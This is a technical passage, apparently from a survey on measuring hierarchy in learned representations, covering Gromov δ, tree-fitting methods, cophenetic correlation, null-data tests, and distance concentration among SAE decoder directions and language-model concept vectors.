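The construction starts from a base point $w$ and the Gromov products $(x|y)_w$. Each chain of points from $x$ to $y$ has a smallest product between consecutive points, and the largest of these minimums over all chains replaces $(x|y)_w$. Single-linkage clustering can compute these values, with large products in place of short distances. The new products fit a tree exactly, and converting them back to distances gives $d_T$.

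The logarithm comes from the length of the chains. By the definition of δ, replacing two neighbouring links with one direct link introduces an error of at most δ. Repeatedly halving the number of links reduces a chain of 8 links to one in three rounds, with a total error of at most 3δ. The longest possible chain has $n-2$ links, because it can use every point except the base. The factor of 2 comes from converting products to distances.

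For the unit square with base point a, the new product of b and d is 0.707 instead of 0.293, so b and d are 0.586 apart in the tree instead of 1.414. The error is 0.828, which equals the theorem's bound of 2δ for four points.

In units of the diameter, the largest allowed error is relative δ times $\log_2(n-2)$. Once this reaches 1, the guarantee is empty, since it allows an error as large as the largest distance:

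| Number of points | Relative δ at which the guarantee is empty | Relative δ needed to guarantee errors below 10% of the diameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 16,384 | 0.071 | 0.007 |
| 34 million | 0.040 | 0.004 |

Khrulkov and colleagues used samples of 1,000 points, so their values of 0.17 to 0.26 are too high for the theorem to guarantee anything. A good tree might still exist, because the theorem only bounds the worst-case error. But Houedry and colleagues cite a construction in hyperbolic space for which the error grows with $\log n$, so no better general guarantee of this kind is possible.

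### Fitting a tree and measuring the error

Because the guarantee is so weak for large sets, a more informative test is to fit a tree and measure how far its distances are from the originals. Neighbor joining, a standard method from biology, builds the tree by repeatedly joining two neighboring points. It recovers the tree when the original distances fit one exactly, but its errors on other data have no guaranteed limit.

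*Tree! I am no Tree! I am a Low Dimensional Hyperbolic Embedding* (Sonthalia and Gilbert, 2020) introduced a faster method called TreeRep. It picks three points and connects them to a new junction. It then uses Gromov products to find where each remaining point would attach, sorts the points into seven zones, and repeats the procedure within each zone. If δ is 0, TreeRep recovers the original tree exactly. Otherwise, placing a point adds an error of at most δ to its distances from two of the three starting points, but the paper gives no limit on the error in the finished tree.

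Houedry and colleagues' method, DeltaZero, first changes the distances to make them more tree-like. It minimises a weighted sum of δ and the difference between the new distances and the originals. The exact δ is hard to reduce gradually because it depends only on the worst quadruple of points, so DeltaZero uses a smooth approximation to the maximum and estimates it from random batches of 32 points. After each step, it restores the triangle inequality by replacing any distance longer than a route through other points with the length of the shortest such route. Gromov's construction then turns the adjusted distances into a tree.

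Houedry and colleagues compared the methods on five graphs and two tables of biological measurements. One table recorded gene activity in 3,005 mouse brain cells, and the other described 396 samples of mixed microbial DNA. Cosine distances in the two tables had diameters of 0.87 and 0.99. The largest error for any pair was:

| Method | Brain cells | Microbial samples |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaZero | 0.24 | 0.70 |
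| Gromov's construction | 0.43 | 1.01 |
| Neighbor joining | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| TreeRep | 0.66 | 1.60 |

DeltaZero had the smallest worst-case error on all seven datasets. Even so, its tree misstated the distance between at least one pair of brain cells by 28% of the diameter, and between at least one pair of microbial samples by 71%. On the graphs, the largest error ranged from 23% to 40% of the diameter. Typical errors may be much smaller, so an analyst should also report the average error.

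Like clustering, these methods return a tree for any input. DeltaZero can also make a dendrogram look more convincing, because it changes the distances before building the tree. Houedry and colleagues tested it on a random graph of five communities. The chance of a connection was the same between any two communities, so they did not form larger groups. After optimisation, the dendrogram separated the communities more clearly, and Houedry and colleagues described its hierarchical structure as better and more balanced, but the levels above the communities had no basis in how the graph was made. Anyone who uses DeltaZero to look for a hierarchy should therefore calculate δ from the original distances and measure the tree's errors against them.

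## Measuring how well a dendrogram fits: cophenetic correlation

A dendrogram is a fitted tree too, but researchers usually judge it by a correlation instead of by its largest error. The cophenetic distance between two points is the height at which the dendrogram first puts them in the same group. The cophenetic correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between these heights and the original distances, taken over all pairs of points:

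$$c = \frac{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar d)(t_{ij}-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar d)^2\,\sum_{i<j}(t_{ij}-\bar t)^2}}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the original distance between points $i$ and $j$, $t_{ij}$ is their cophenetic distance, and $\bar d$ and $\bar t$ are the averages.

The idea goes back to a 1962 paper by Robert Sokal and James Rohlf. They measured how much two trees differ by turning each tree into a table of cophenetic values and comparing the tables, according to *Cophenetic metrics for phylogenetic trees, after Sokal and Rohlf* (Cardona, Mir and colleagues, 2013). Comparing a single tree's table with the original distances measures how well that tree fits them.

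With average linkage, the examples from earlier sections give these values:

| | Merge heights | Cophenetic correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved tree | 2, 2, 4 | 1 |
| Star | 2, 2, 2 | Undefined |
| Unit square | 1, 1, 1.207 | 0.5 |
| Five textbook points | 1, 2.6, 4.1, 5.2 | 0.991 |

The star has no cophenetic correlation because its distances are all equal, so the formula divides zero by zero. The square's correlation is 0.5 whichever of its four tied sides the software merges first.

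### Why average linkage scores highest

Because average linkage uses mean distances as merge heights, $c^2$ is the variance of the heights divided by the variance of the distances. This is the share of the variation in distance that the dendrogram explains. The square's dendrogram explains a quarter of it. Even a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variation unexplained.

For a given order of merges, no heights correlate better with the distances than those from average linkage, because group means minimize squared error. In *A Review of Classification*, Cormack (1971) reports that many researchers had noticed that average linkage scored highest, and that some chose it for that reason. He also reports that Farris explained the pattern algebraically in 1969. A high cophenetic correlation therefore partly reflects the choice of linkage.

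Average linkage does not always find the best order of merges, though. For four points on a line at 0, 1.1, 2.1 and 3.2, average linkage merges the middle two first and gives a correlation of 0.53, but pairing the first two points and the last two would give 0.60.

The correlation also does not measure errors of scale. In the earlier example of two tight groups with a stray point halfway between them, single linkage halves every distance from one group to the other, yet the cophenetic correlation is 0.96.

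### What data without a hierarchy can score

Researchers often judge the cophenetic correlation coefficient against a fixed threshold. *Culturally transmitted song exchange between humpback whales* treats 0.8 and above as high. MathWorks' MATLAB manual page *cophenet* describes a tree of exam grades with a coefficient of 0.63 as "reasonably good". *A new method for evaluating the impacts of semantic similarity measures* warns that hierarchical clustering creates groups even in unrelated data, and uses the coefficient to check them.

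The coefficient is a poor check because the clustering algorithm has already fitted the tree to the same distances. Three points show how much this helps. If $u$ is the position of the middle distance between the shortest ($u = 0$) and the longest ($u = 1$), then average linkage gives

$$c = \frac{1+u}{2\sqrt{1-u+u^2}},$$

which is never below 0.5. If the three distances are independent random numbers between 1 and 2, all equally likely, $c$ averages 0.82, and it exceeds 0.8 in 60% of cases.

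This advantage shrinks as the number of points grows. If someone chose the order of merges without looking at the distances, then set each merge's height to the mean distance between the two clusters it joins, the tree would explain on average $2/(n+1)$ of the variance in independent random distances between $n$ points. That is half for three points, about 10% for twenty and 0.2% for a thousand. Clustering explains more because it uses the distances to choose the merges.

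Distances between real points are not independent, however, and a large set can score well without any groups. If 1,024 points lie at equal intervals on a line, and average linkage merges neighbours into pairs, pairs into fours, and so on, the correlation is 0.76. It stays near that value however many points there are. Gentleman's manual page gives 0.77 for a dendrogram of arrest figures from the American states, but a smooth spread with no groups could also produce that value.

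One wide gap can push the coefficient higher still. With two groups of ten points, 100 of the 190 pairs are across the groups. Suppose the average distance across groups exceeds the average distance within a group by four standard deviations, with the same standard deviation for both kinds of distance. If the last merge joins the two groups, the correlation is at least 0.89, even if every branch inside them is arbitrary. A single outlier can have the same effect. If the average distance from one of twenty points to the rest exceeds the average distance among the rest by ten such standard deviations, the correlation is at least 0.95. It therefore helps to recalculate the coefficient without the outliers and separately within each large branch.

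An ordinary p-value for the correlation does not solve the problem, because the standard calculation wrongly assumes that the pairs are independent and that the tree was not fitted to them. *How Can Phytoplankton Pigments Be Best Used to Characterize Surface Ocean Phytoplankton* uses such a p-value to validate dendrograms, counting values below 0.05 as significant. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, so a correlation of just 0.003 would be significant at that threshold.

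### Comparing with null data

A better approach is to find out what the same procedure gives on data without a hierarchy. This idea is nearly as old as the coefficient. WordDisk's *Cophenetic correlation* lists a 1968 paper by Rohlf and David Fisher on testing for hierarchical structure in random data sets. Bock (1996) explains that the approach requires simulation because the path from data to dendrogram is usually too complex to derive the exact distribution of such a statistic under randomness.

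The analyst generates many null data sets, computes distances and clusters the points as for the real data, and records each cophenetic correlation. Each null set needs as many points as the real one because the correlation expected by chance depends on the number of points. The analyst also chooses which other properties of the real data to preserve. If $t$ of $T$ null sets score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is $(t+1)/(T+1)$. With 999 null sets, 12 such scores give a p-value of 0.013.

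A report should give the null scores along with the p-value. With a large dictionary, a correlation of 0.78 on the real data may be statistically significant against null values around 0.76, but it is hardly a sign of strong hierarchy. If the null data have no clusters, data with just two flat clusters can easily score higher.

### Scoring distances that the clustering did not use

The analyst can also build the dendrogram from one set of distances and correlate its heights with a second set for the same points. For embeddings or decoder directions, the analyst can split the coordinates at random into two halves and compute a distance matrix from each. If the coordinates are independent noise, the two matrices are unrelated, so the correlation averages zero rather than being inflated. In 1971 Cormack recommended a similar method, dividing the variables into subsets and clustering each subset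 separately. He thought such studies would be highly informative and was surprised that there were so few.

For distances based on activations, the halves can be two sets of documents. This tests whether the distances are repeatable, but not whether they are hierarchical. If two features seem close only because of a few odd documents in the first set, they will not seem close in the second. But features that really are arranged in a square will form a square in both sets, and the cophenetic correlation in the second set will again be about 0.5.

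### Testing one split at a time

The cophenetic correlation is a single number for the whole dendrogram, so it cannot show which branches are well supported. According to *Nested partitions from hierarchical clustering statistical validation* (2019), the most popular way to get groups from a dendrogram has historically been to cut it at one height, which gives a single flat division. Testing every branch could give nested groups, but a dendrogram of 1,000 features has 999 merges, and about 50 would pass at the 5% level by chance if the tests were accurate and there were no real groups.

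Kimes, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering*, developed a test that deals with both the clustering and the number of tests. At each merge, the null hypothesis is that all the points below it come from a single Gaussian distribution. The test has four steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the points below the merge.
2. Draw 1,000 sets of the same size from it.
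3. Cluster each set with the same algorithm and take its top two groups.
4. Compare how tight those groups are with how tight the real ones are.

The cluster index is one measure of tightness. It is the sum of squared distances from the points to their own group's mean, divided by the sum of their squared distances to the overall mean, so smaller values mean tighter groups. In an example with 150 points, the second merge from the top joined groups of 43 and 53. None of the 1,000 simulated sets had a cluster index as low as the real one. When Kimes and colleagues used the merge height instead, the p-value was 0.020.

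Fitting the Gaussian is difficult in many dimensions because its covariance matrix has so many distinct entries, about 2.1 million in a 2,048-dimensional space. Rotating the data does not change Euclidean distances, so Kimes and colleagues need only the 2,048 variances along the main axes. They reduce the number further by assuming a few large variances and the same background noise in every direction.

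The procedure starts at the root and goes below a merge only if that merge is significant. The significance cutoff also gets stricter for smaller branches. For a branch with $N_j$ of the $N$ points, it is

$$\alpha_j = \alpha\,\frac{N_j-1}{N-1}.$$

This keeps the chance of even one false split in the whole dendrogram at or below $\alpha$. Stopping also matters because half of a Gaussian cluster is no longer Gaussian, so tests below a false split can give significant but meaningless results.

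Testing small branches takes many simulations. With a thousand features and $\alpha = 0.05$, the cutoff for a branch of 11 features is 0.0005, and a p-value of the form $(t+1)/(T+1)$ can fall below that only with at least 2,000 simulated sets. Kimes and colleagues also offer an approximation that fits a normal curve to the simulated values and can give much smaller p-values.

A significant split rules out a single Gaussian but does not prove two groups exist. Points spread evenly along a line have a cluster index of 0.25 when split in the middle, compared with 0.36 for a Gaussian on a line. With enough points, the test will therefore find a significant split in the evenly spread points, although there is no gap between them. Decoder directions scaled to unit length lie on a sphere, so they are not exactly Gaussian either.

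Ecologists use a similar procedure that shuffles the data instead of fitting a Gaussian. PRIMER-e's *Similarity profiles (SIMPROF)* describes a permutation test for structure within a group of samples, mainly for testing successive groups in a dendrogram. *Interpretable Clustering with the Distinguishability Criterion* (2024) tests only the first split, using an estimate of how often points would be assigned to the wrong cluster. With 5,000 simulated null datasets of 150 points, the 5% cutoff was 0.094 and the false positive rate was 4.8%. A bootstrap version was more conservative, with a false positive rate of 1%.

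### Testing whether two clusters have different means

A standard test comparing the means of two clusters can't replace the simulations, because clustering puts distant points in different groups even when the data are pure noise. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) demonstrate this in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. They simulated 2,000 sets of 100 points from one Gaussian cloud, used average linkage to divide each set into three clusters, and compared two of the clusters at random. The standard test produced far too many small p-values.

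Splitting the points into two halves does not help. After clustering the first half, the analyst still has to assign the points of the second half to clusters, and does so by their position. The assigned groups then differ in position by construction, so the test fails again. (The held-out scores above avoid this because both sets of distances describe the same features, so nothing needs a new assignment.)

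Gao and colleagues instead compute a p-value that accounts for the clustering. They consider moving the two clusters together or apart along the line between their means, and find all the separations at which the algorithm would still return the same two clusters. The p-value is the probability that the separation is at least as large as the observed one, given that it is one of those separations.

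Suppose two clusters of ten points in a plane have means 3 apart, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and the algorithm would return these clusters only at separations of 2.8 or more. The standard test gives a p-value of about 2 in 10 billion. The conditional one is

$$\frac{e^{-3^2/0.4}}{e^{-2.8^2/0.4}} = e^{-2.9} \approx 0.055,$$

where 0.4 is twice the variance of the difference between the means in each direction. Almost all of the apparent evidence came from the clustering. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends the method to a difference in one coordinate, for hierarchical and k-means clusters.

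This test is less useful for hierarchy than the simulation tests. It assumes that each point is a true position plus independent Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction. Averages over a sample of texts might meet this assumption, but a decoder direction is a fixed vector with no obvious noise to measure. Even when the assumption holds, a small p-value shows only that the two clusters have different average positions, which is also true of the two halves of an evenly spread line.

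### A version for graphs of SAE features

Grandien and colleagues adapted the coefficient to hierarchies in which inner nodes are also features and a child can have several parents. They trained several kinds of SAE on CLIP image embeddings. For most of them, they drew an edge from one feature to another if the first was active in at least 90% of the cases where the second was, weighted by the second's strength. They then removed redundant edges and noisy parts of the graph. H-SAE already has a fixed hierarchy of 361 parents with 16 children each.

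Such a graph has no merge heights, so they used the depth of two leaves' lowest common ancestor, the most specific feature above both. An artificial root at depth 0 connects leaves that otherwise have no common ancestor. In place of distance, they used the similarity between the average embeddings of the images that activate each leaf most strongly. Depth and similarity should both be higher for related leaves, so a positive correlation indicates a good fit. They found:

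| SAE | What distinguishes it | Leaves | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | Standard design that keeps the 64 strongest features | 1,884 | 0.187 |
| EWG-SAE | Groups of features with different sparsity penalties | 808 | 0.022 |
| ArchMSAE | Nested dictionaries of increasing size | 922 | 0.220 |
| ActMSAE | Training at several levels of sparsity at once | 1,971 | 0.252 |
| H-SAE | Fixed two-level hierarchy | 5,776 | 0.077 |

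These values are not comparable to the much higher 0.8 that researchers expect of a dendrogram, because a dendrogram's heights come from the same distances that it is scored on. Here, the edges come from which features are active together, or from the design of H-SAE, so the graph need not match the similarities. Assigning the leaves to positions at random would give a correlation of zero on average, and comparing the observed correlation with many such assignments would give a p-value.

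The number of levels also limits the correlation. Except in ActMSAE, the graphs have essentially two levels, so the coefficient mainly reflects whether leaves with the same parent are more similar than other leaves. In H-SAE, only 43,320 of the 16.7 million pairs of leaves (0.26%) share a parent. If the similarities were normally distributed, the correlation could not exceed about 0.16, even if those were the most similar pairs.

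Ranking the SAEs by this number is therefore risky. Grandien and colleagues note that the low values for EWG-SAE and H-SAE match their separate finding that siblings in both are about as similar as random pairs. But siblings are so rare in H-SAE that a correlation of 0.077 means they are about 1.5 standard deviations more similar than other pairs. In EWG-SAE, where siblings are much more common, a correlation of 0.022 means they are about a tenth of a standard deviation more similar. Both findings can be true of H-SAE if the similarities between its features hardly vary, because even a small difference is then large relative to the spread. Reporting the average similarity of siblings and non-siblings, along with the spread, would separate the two cases.

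## Why unstructured directions in many dimensions can pass

Random vectors have no hierarchy, but in many dimensions they do well on the ultrametric test and on relative δ. This is because the distances between independent random points become nearly equal as the number of dimensions grows (distance concentration). Nearly equal distances fit a star, which is a valid tree with no groups.

### Random unit vectors in 2,304 dimensions

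The activations between layers of the language model Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 coordinates, so the decoder directions of an SAE trained on them also have 2,304 coordinates. If these directions were random unit vectors instead, the cosine between any two would have a mean of 0, because positive and negative values are equally likely. If we rotate the space so that one vector lies along a coordinate axis, the cosine is the other vector's coordinate on that axis. The squares of that vector's coordinates add up to 1, and all its coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/2,304. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√2304 = 1/48, or about 0.021.

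The distance between two unit vectors is $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. A cosine of 0 gives a distance of 1.414, and changing the cosine by 0.021 changes the distance by about 0.015. Distances are therefore 1.414 ± 0.015, a spread of 1%. Even among the 134 million pairs in a dictionary of 16,384 such vectors, every distance should fall between about 1.33 and 1.50.

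For four random vectors, each of the sums $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ adds two distances and has a standard deviation of about 0.021. The largest sum exceeds the middle one by 0.018 on average. Over 50,000 random quadruples, the largest value of this gap is typically about 0.11. Dividing that by the diameter, which is about 1.48 for a thousand vectors, gives a relative δ that usually falls between 0.065 and 0.08. Checking all 41 billion quadruples would raise the relative δ only to about 0.11.

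By the usual reading, a relative δ this low means a nearly perfect tree. It is lower than the 0.093 of the five textbook points, and much lower than the 0.17 to 0.26 that led Khrulkov and colleagues to call image features strongly hyperbolic. But the quartet score averages about 0.5, as it does for any noise:

| | Random unit vectors | Five textbook points |
|---|---|---|
| Relative δ | about 0.07 | 0.093 |
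| Triangles whose two larger angles differ by less than 2° | 92% | 0% |
| Average quartet score | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Average inner edge ÷ average distance | 0.006 | 0.32 |
| Triangles whose shortest side is at least 15% shorter than the middle one | 0% | 90% |

The first two rows favour the random vectors, and the other three show that they have no groups.

### Why δ and the quartet score disagree

A star-shaped tree with arms of length 0.707 puts every pair of points 1.414 apart, which matches the random distances to within about 1%. This common distance makes up almost all of the diameter, so relative δ is low. The common distance cancels out of the quartet score, leaving noise divided by noise. It also cancels out of the cophenetic correlation, because that formula subtracts the averages.

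Both results are correct. The distances are close to those of a tree, but that tree is a star, and the small deviations from it show no sign of branching.

A low δ also cannot show whether weak groups exist. Suppose features in the same group have an average cosine of 0.1, while features in different groups still average 0. Distances within a group are then about 1.342, almost five standard deviations below the rest. For two features from one group and two from another, the quartet score drops to about 0.15. But the largest relative δ over random quadruples stays near 0.07, because most quadruples contain features from four different groups.

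Using squared distances roughly doubles relative δ for the random vectors, to about 0.14. With either kind of distance, relative δ falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the dimension. For random unit vectors, going from 64 to 512 dimensions, as in the SegFormer stages that Hasan and colleagues compared, would cut relative δ by more than half.

### Murtagh's experiments

Murtagh measured the effect on triangles, using his coefficient, which is the share of triangles whose two larger angles differ by less than 2 degrees. He drew 100 points from a single Gaussian cloud with no clusters and sampled 300 triangles. He then repeated the experiment in more dimensions and with clustered data:

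| Dimensions | One cloud | Two well-separated clusters | Four overlapping clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| 20,000 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| 200,000 | 0.96 | not reported | 0.66 |

Three more runs with one cloud in 200,000 dimensions gave 0.96, 0.98 and 0.96. Points spread uniformly in a cube and random strings of zeros and ones behaved similarly.

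In that many dimensions, practically every triangle of three different points should pass. The few percent of triples that don't pass may contain a repeated point, and so not form a triangle. Three independent draws from 100 points include a repeat about 3% of the time.

In every row, the data without clusters scored higher than the data with clusters. Ranking embeddings by this coefficient could therefore put noise ahead of real groups. One reason is that triangles with a very short base, which are common when clusters are tight and far apart, easily fail the 2-degree tolerance.

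The type of triangle distinguishes the cases better. For the single cloud in 2,000 dimensions, 77% of triangles were equilateral and 4% were isosceles with a small base. In 20,000 dimensions, the single cloud had no small-base triangles, whereas they were the large majority for two clusters.

Murtagh concluded from these experiments that high-dimensional data are inherently hierarchical. He qualifies this in *The Remarkable Simplicity of Very High Dimensional Data* (2018), where he calls the hierarchy possibly "trivial" but keeps the term because the same definition also covers the relationships between clusters.

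The distances themselves can also reveal clusters in high dimensions. The histogram of distances for Murtagh's four clusters had seven separate peaks in 200,000 dimensions, but these peaks merged in 20 dimensions. Random unit vectors give a single narrow peak.

### When random points converge to an ultrametric

Zubarev (2013), in *On stochastic generation of ultrametrics in high-dimensional Euclidean spaces*, proved what happens to such distances as the number of dimensions $n$ grows while the number of points stays fixed. He divides each distance by $\sqrt{n}$ so that it does not grow with the dimension. Suppose the coordinates are independent, those of point a have mean $m_a$ and variance $\sigma_a^2$, and those of point b have mean $m_b$ and variance $\sigma_b^2$. The distance between the points then converges to

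$$\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + (m_a - m_b)^2}.$$

The proof uses the law of large numbers. The squared distance is a sum of $n$ independent contributions, one per coordinate, and their average converges to its expected value. If all the points have the same mean and variance, every distance divided by $\sqrt{n}$ converges to $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so the limit is a star.

The formula also explains why Murtagh's four clusters scored so low. Their means were 0, 3, 5 and 8 on every coordinate, with standard deviations of 1, 2, 1 and 3. Points from the first three clusters end up at distances of 3.74, 5.20 and 3.00 from each other, which violates the ultrametric inequality. Every other triple from three different clusters violates it too. Such triples make up about 38% of the total, and all the others pass in the limit, so the coefficient should level off near 0.62 rather than approach 1 as the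 dimension grows. Murtagh's value of 0.66 is close to this prediction.

Zubarev also proved that nested sampling converges to an ultrametric with real groups. If we draw centres at random with variance $\sigma_1^2$ in each coordinate, then draw points around each centre with variance $\sigma_2^2$, distances converge to $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_2$ within a group and to $\sqrt{2(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)}$ between groups. Each further round of sampling around the latest points adds another level.

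He checked this with nine points in three groups, using 10,000 dimensions and variances of 1. The formula predicts 1.414 within groups and 2 between them. The simulated distances ranged from 1.402 to 1.420 within groups and from 1.959 to 2.028 between groups.

Nested sampling produces tree-like distances because independent random steps are nearly perpendicular in many dimensions, so squared distances are close to path lengths in a tree. The tree is ultrametric because all the points are the same number of steps from the start. The hierarchy comes from the nested sampling, and high dimension makes it easier to see. Points drawn independently in the same number of dimensions form a star-shaped tree instead.

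### How many dimensions count

Real features do not vary equally in every direction, and the theorems need many directions to matter. Murtagh restates a condition from work by Hall, Marron, Neeman and others on Gaussian clouds with a fixed number of points. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$th main axis, the points become equidistant when

$$\frac{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2} \to 0.$$

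This ratio is $1/n$ when all $n$ variances are equal and 1 when a single axis has all the variance, so its inverse acts as an effective number of dimensions. In a cloud with 2,304 axes whose variances fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the effective number is 42. Distances in that cloud vary by about 11%, compared with 1.5% if all the axes had equal variance.

Zubarev (2018), in *On the ultrametric generated by random distribution of points in Euclidean spaces*, reached a similar conclusion for weakly correlated coordinates. He extended his theorem to cover them and simulated eight points from a three-level hierarchy in up to 2,048 dimensions. The distances approached an ultrametric as the dimension rose when correlations were weak, but not when they were strong.

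Random unit vectors are therefore too simple a comparison for most embeddings, which should be compared with a null that has a similar spread of variances. But whitening makes all the variances equal, which raises the effective number of dimensions to its maximum and moves the points closer to a star. Whitening is central to a dispute about how language models represent hierarchy.

### A claim that parents and children are perpendicular

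*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) predicts that a child concept's vector minus its parent's is perpendicular to the parent's vector. For example, *mammal* minus *animal* should be perpendicular to *animal*.

They reason that using a vector to change *bird* to *fish* in a model's activations should change which animal the model is likely to name, but not how likely it is to name an animal at all. The difference between *bird* and *fish* should therefore be perpendicular to *animal*. In slides from their conference talk, they add that successive differences down a chain, such as *animal* minus *organism* and *mammal* minus *animal*, are perpendicular to each other.

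If this holds, squared distances along a single chain of ancestors are path lengths in a tree. Squared distances across a whole taxonomy may not be, because the theory does not require siblings' components to be perpendicular to each other.

To test the prediction, Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 957 WordNet concepts in Gemma. They whitened the model's unembedding vectors, which it uses to score possible next words. For each concept, they took 70% of the words under it and looked for a direction in which those words have a large average compared with their spread. If the words vary equally in every direction, the concept vector is their average. As predicted, the cosine between the parent's vector and the child's vector minus the parent's was close to zero. They also reported that the vectors for sets of categories, such as *mammal*, *bird*, *reptile* and *fish*, form the corners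 of simplices (triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional versions) or other polytopes.

### The same geometry from nonsense concepts

Golechha and colleagues objected in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) that both results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They ran Park and colleagues' code on five made-up categories, each a list of unrelated objects, and got similar perpendicular vectors and simplices. The results were similar again when they used real animal categories but replaced the model's unembedding vectors with random ones. The vectors for joy and sadness were also nearly perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

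Their explanation begins with a model that has at least as many dimensions as words. Whitening can then make all the word vectors perpendicular, whatever the model has learned. Suppose they also have length 1, and a concept's vector is the average of its words. If the parent $p$ has $k$ words and the child $c$ has some of those same words, then

$$p \cdot c = \frac{1}{k} \quad\text{and}\quad p \cdot p = \frac{1}{k}, \quad\text{so}\quad p \cdot (c - p) = 0.$$

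This is true of any nested groups of words, including nonsensical ones.

Gemma 2B has 2,048 dimensions and 256,128 tokens, so whitening cannot make all its word vectors perpendicular. But random directions in that many dimensions have cosines of only about ±0.022, so the result still holds approximately. Golechha and colleagues argue that directions would have to be closer to perpendicular than this to be evidence of a hierarchy.

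They also object to the polytopes, because four points form a tetrahedron unless they all lie in one plane, which is very unlikely for four vectors in 2,048 dimensions. Another random vector will almost certainly lie outside the tetrahedron. Finding that four categories form a tetrahedron is therefore no evidence that the model has learned those categories.

### Which baseline can settle it

Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and added two. One replaces each parent with a random concept, which makes the cosines clearly nonzero. He took this as evidence that high dimension alone does not explain the result.

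However, that baseline cannot rule out the objection. If $p$ and $c$ are unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between $p$ and $c - p$ is −0.71, so in high dimensions we should expect a cosine far from zero for random parents. The value of zero comes from the overlap between the child's words and the parent's, and replacing the parent removes that overlap.

The other baseline is better because it shuffles the unembedding vectors among the words. Every concept keeps the same number of words and the same place in the hierarchy, but its vectors no longer come from words with related meanings. The calculation above suggests that this baseline would also give values near zero if each concept's vector used all of its words.

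However, Park and colleagues draw the 70% samples separately for each concept, so only about 70% of the words sampled for the child are also in the parent's sample. For perpendicular words and simple averages, the expected cosine is then about −0.24 if the child has half of the parent's words, and −0.10 if it has a tenth. The effect is smaller for words with related meanings because they share a common direction. Different samples from the same concept then have similar averages, and the cosine stays closer to zero.

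Nava and Wyart repeated the measurement on Gemma 2B with both kinds of baseline. Real parents and children gave values near zero, while random parents and shuffled vectors did not. Calling the perpendicular result "trivially true" is therefore too strong, because real concepts differ from shuffled ones when the samples are separate. The criticism of the polytopes still stands, and a cosine near zero is still not evidence of hierarchy without a suitable baseline.

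### What word co-occurrence explains

Nava and Wyart also asked whether the perpendicular pattern requires a special mechanism in the language model. They built artificial embeddings from their formula for how co-occurrence falls with distance in WordNet, without using any language-model vectors. These embeddings gave nearly the same pattern, with more variation. The pattern was not exactly perpendicular even without noise.

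A parent word with two child words shows why. Under their formula, the cosine between two words $d$ steps apart in WordNet is $e^{-1.235d}$. The difference between a child word and the parent word has a cosine of −0.60 with the parent word, which is far from perpendicular. If the average of all three words is used as the parent's vector instead, the cosine is −0.04. With the same averaging, three unrelated, perpendicular words would give exactly 0. Most of the apparent perpendicularity comes from averaging, and in this example the unrelated words fit the prediction slightly better than the related ones.

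Their main evidence for a hierarchy comes from a different measurement. For each 15-word tree from WordNet, they computed the main axes along which the word vectors should vary if co-occurrence depends only on distance in the tree. They then measured the overlap between the space spanned by the top $k$ real axes and the space spanned by the top $k$ predicted ones. The overlap is 1 for a perfect match and averages $k/15$ for random axes. Random unit vectors should also score about $k/15$, because they nearly form a star tree, in which no axis stands out.

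Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 trees under each of 21 top-level words. The overlap in both word2vec-type embeddings and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors was well above that in shuffled data. Using trees of seven words let them test 144 top-level words, and most of these also scored above the shuffled data. The pattern was present but much weaker in the middle-layer activations of Gemma and a small Llama model.

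This is evidence that the selected words have a real coarse-to-fine arrangement, and co-occurrence is enough to explain it. A language model might also use the arrangement. The result doesn't show that SAE decoder directions have such an arrangement, because Nava and Wyart didn't test any.

One of their baselines shuffles the 15 vectors among the positions in the same tree, so that *owl* might get the vector for *daisy*. This lowers the overlap with WordNet but leaves the set of distances unchanged, so relative δ, the average quartet score and the share of ultrametric triangles would all stay the same. Tests that use only distances can show that some tree fits the vectors, but checking whether it is the expected tree requires the labels.

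## Choosing comparison data that have no hierarchy

Because even random vectors can have a low relative δ, an analyst has to compare a real dictionary's value with values from null data.

Physicists developed this approach while looking for chaos in irregular measurements such as brain waves and sunspot counts. Simple correlation between successive measurements could make their formulas indicate chaos where there was none. In *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992) therefore generated artificial series, called surrogate data, with the same mean, variance and frequency spectrum as the real series but otherwise random. They then ran the same formula on the real and surrogate series and looked for a difference, a method called surrogate-data testing.

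### Running the test

For learned features, the test has five steps:

1. Fix the points, the distance, the preprocessing and the statistic.
2. Generate $B$ null sets with as many points as the real set.
3. Run the whole calculation on every set, including any scaling, sampling of quadruples or clustering.
4. Count the null sets that look at least as tree-like as the real data, and call this number $b$. For δ and the quartet score, that means a value as low or lower. For the cophenetic correlation, it means as high or higher.
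5. Report the real value, the average and spread of the null values, and the p-value, $(b+1)/(B+1)$.

The added 1s count the real data set along with the null sets. If the real data have no more structure than the null sets, all $B+1$ values come from the same distribution, and the real value is equally likely to have any rank. With 19 null sets, the real value will be the most tree-like by chance one time in 20, and the formula gives a p-value of 1/20 when that happens. Without the added 1s, the p-value would be 0.

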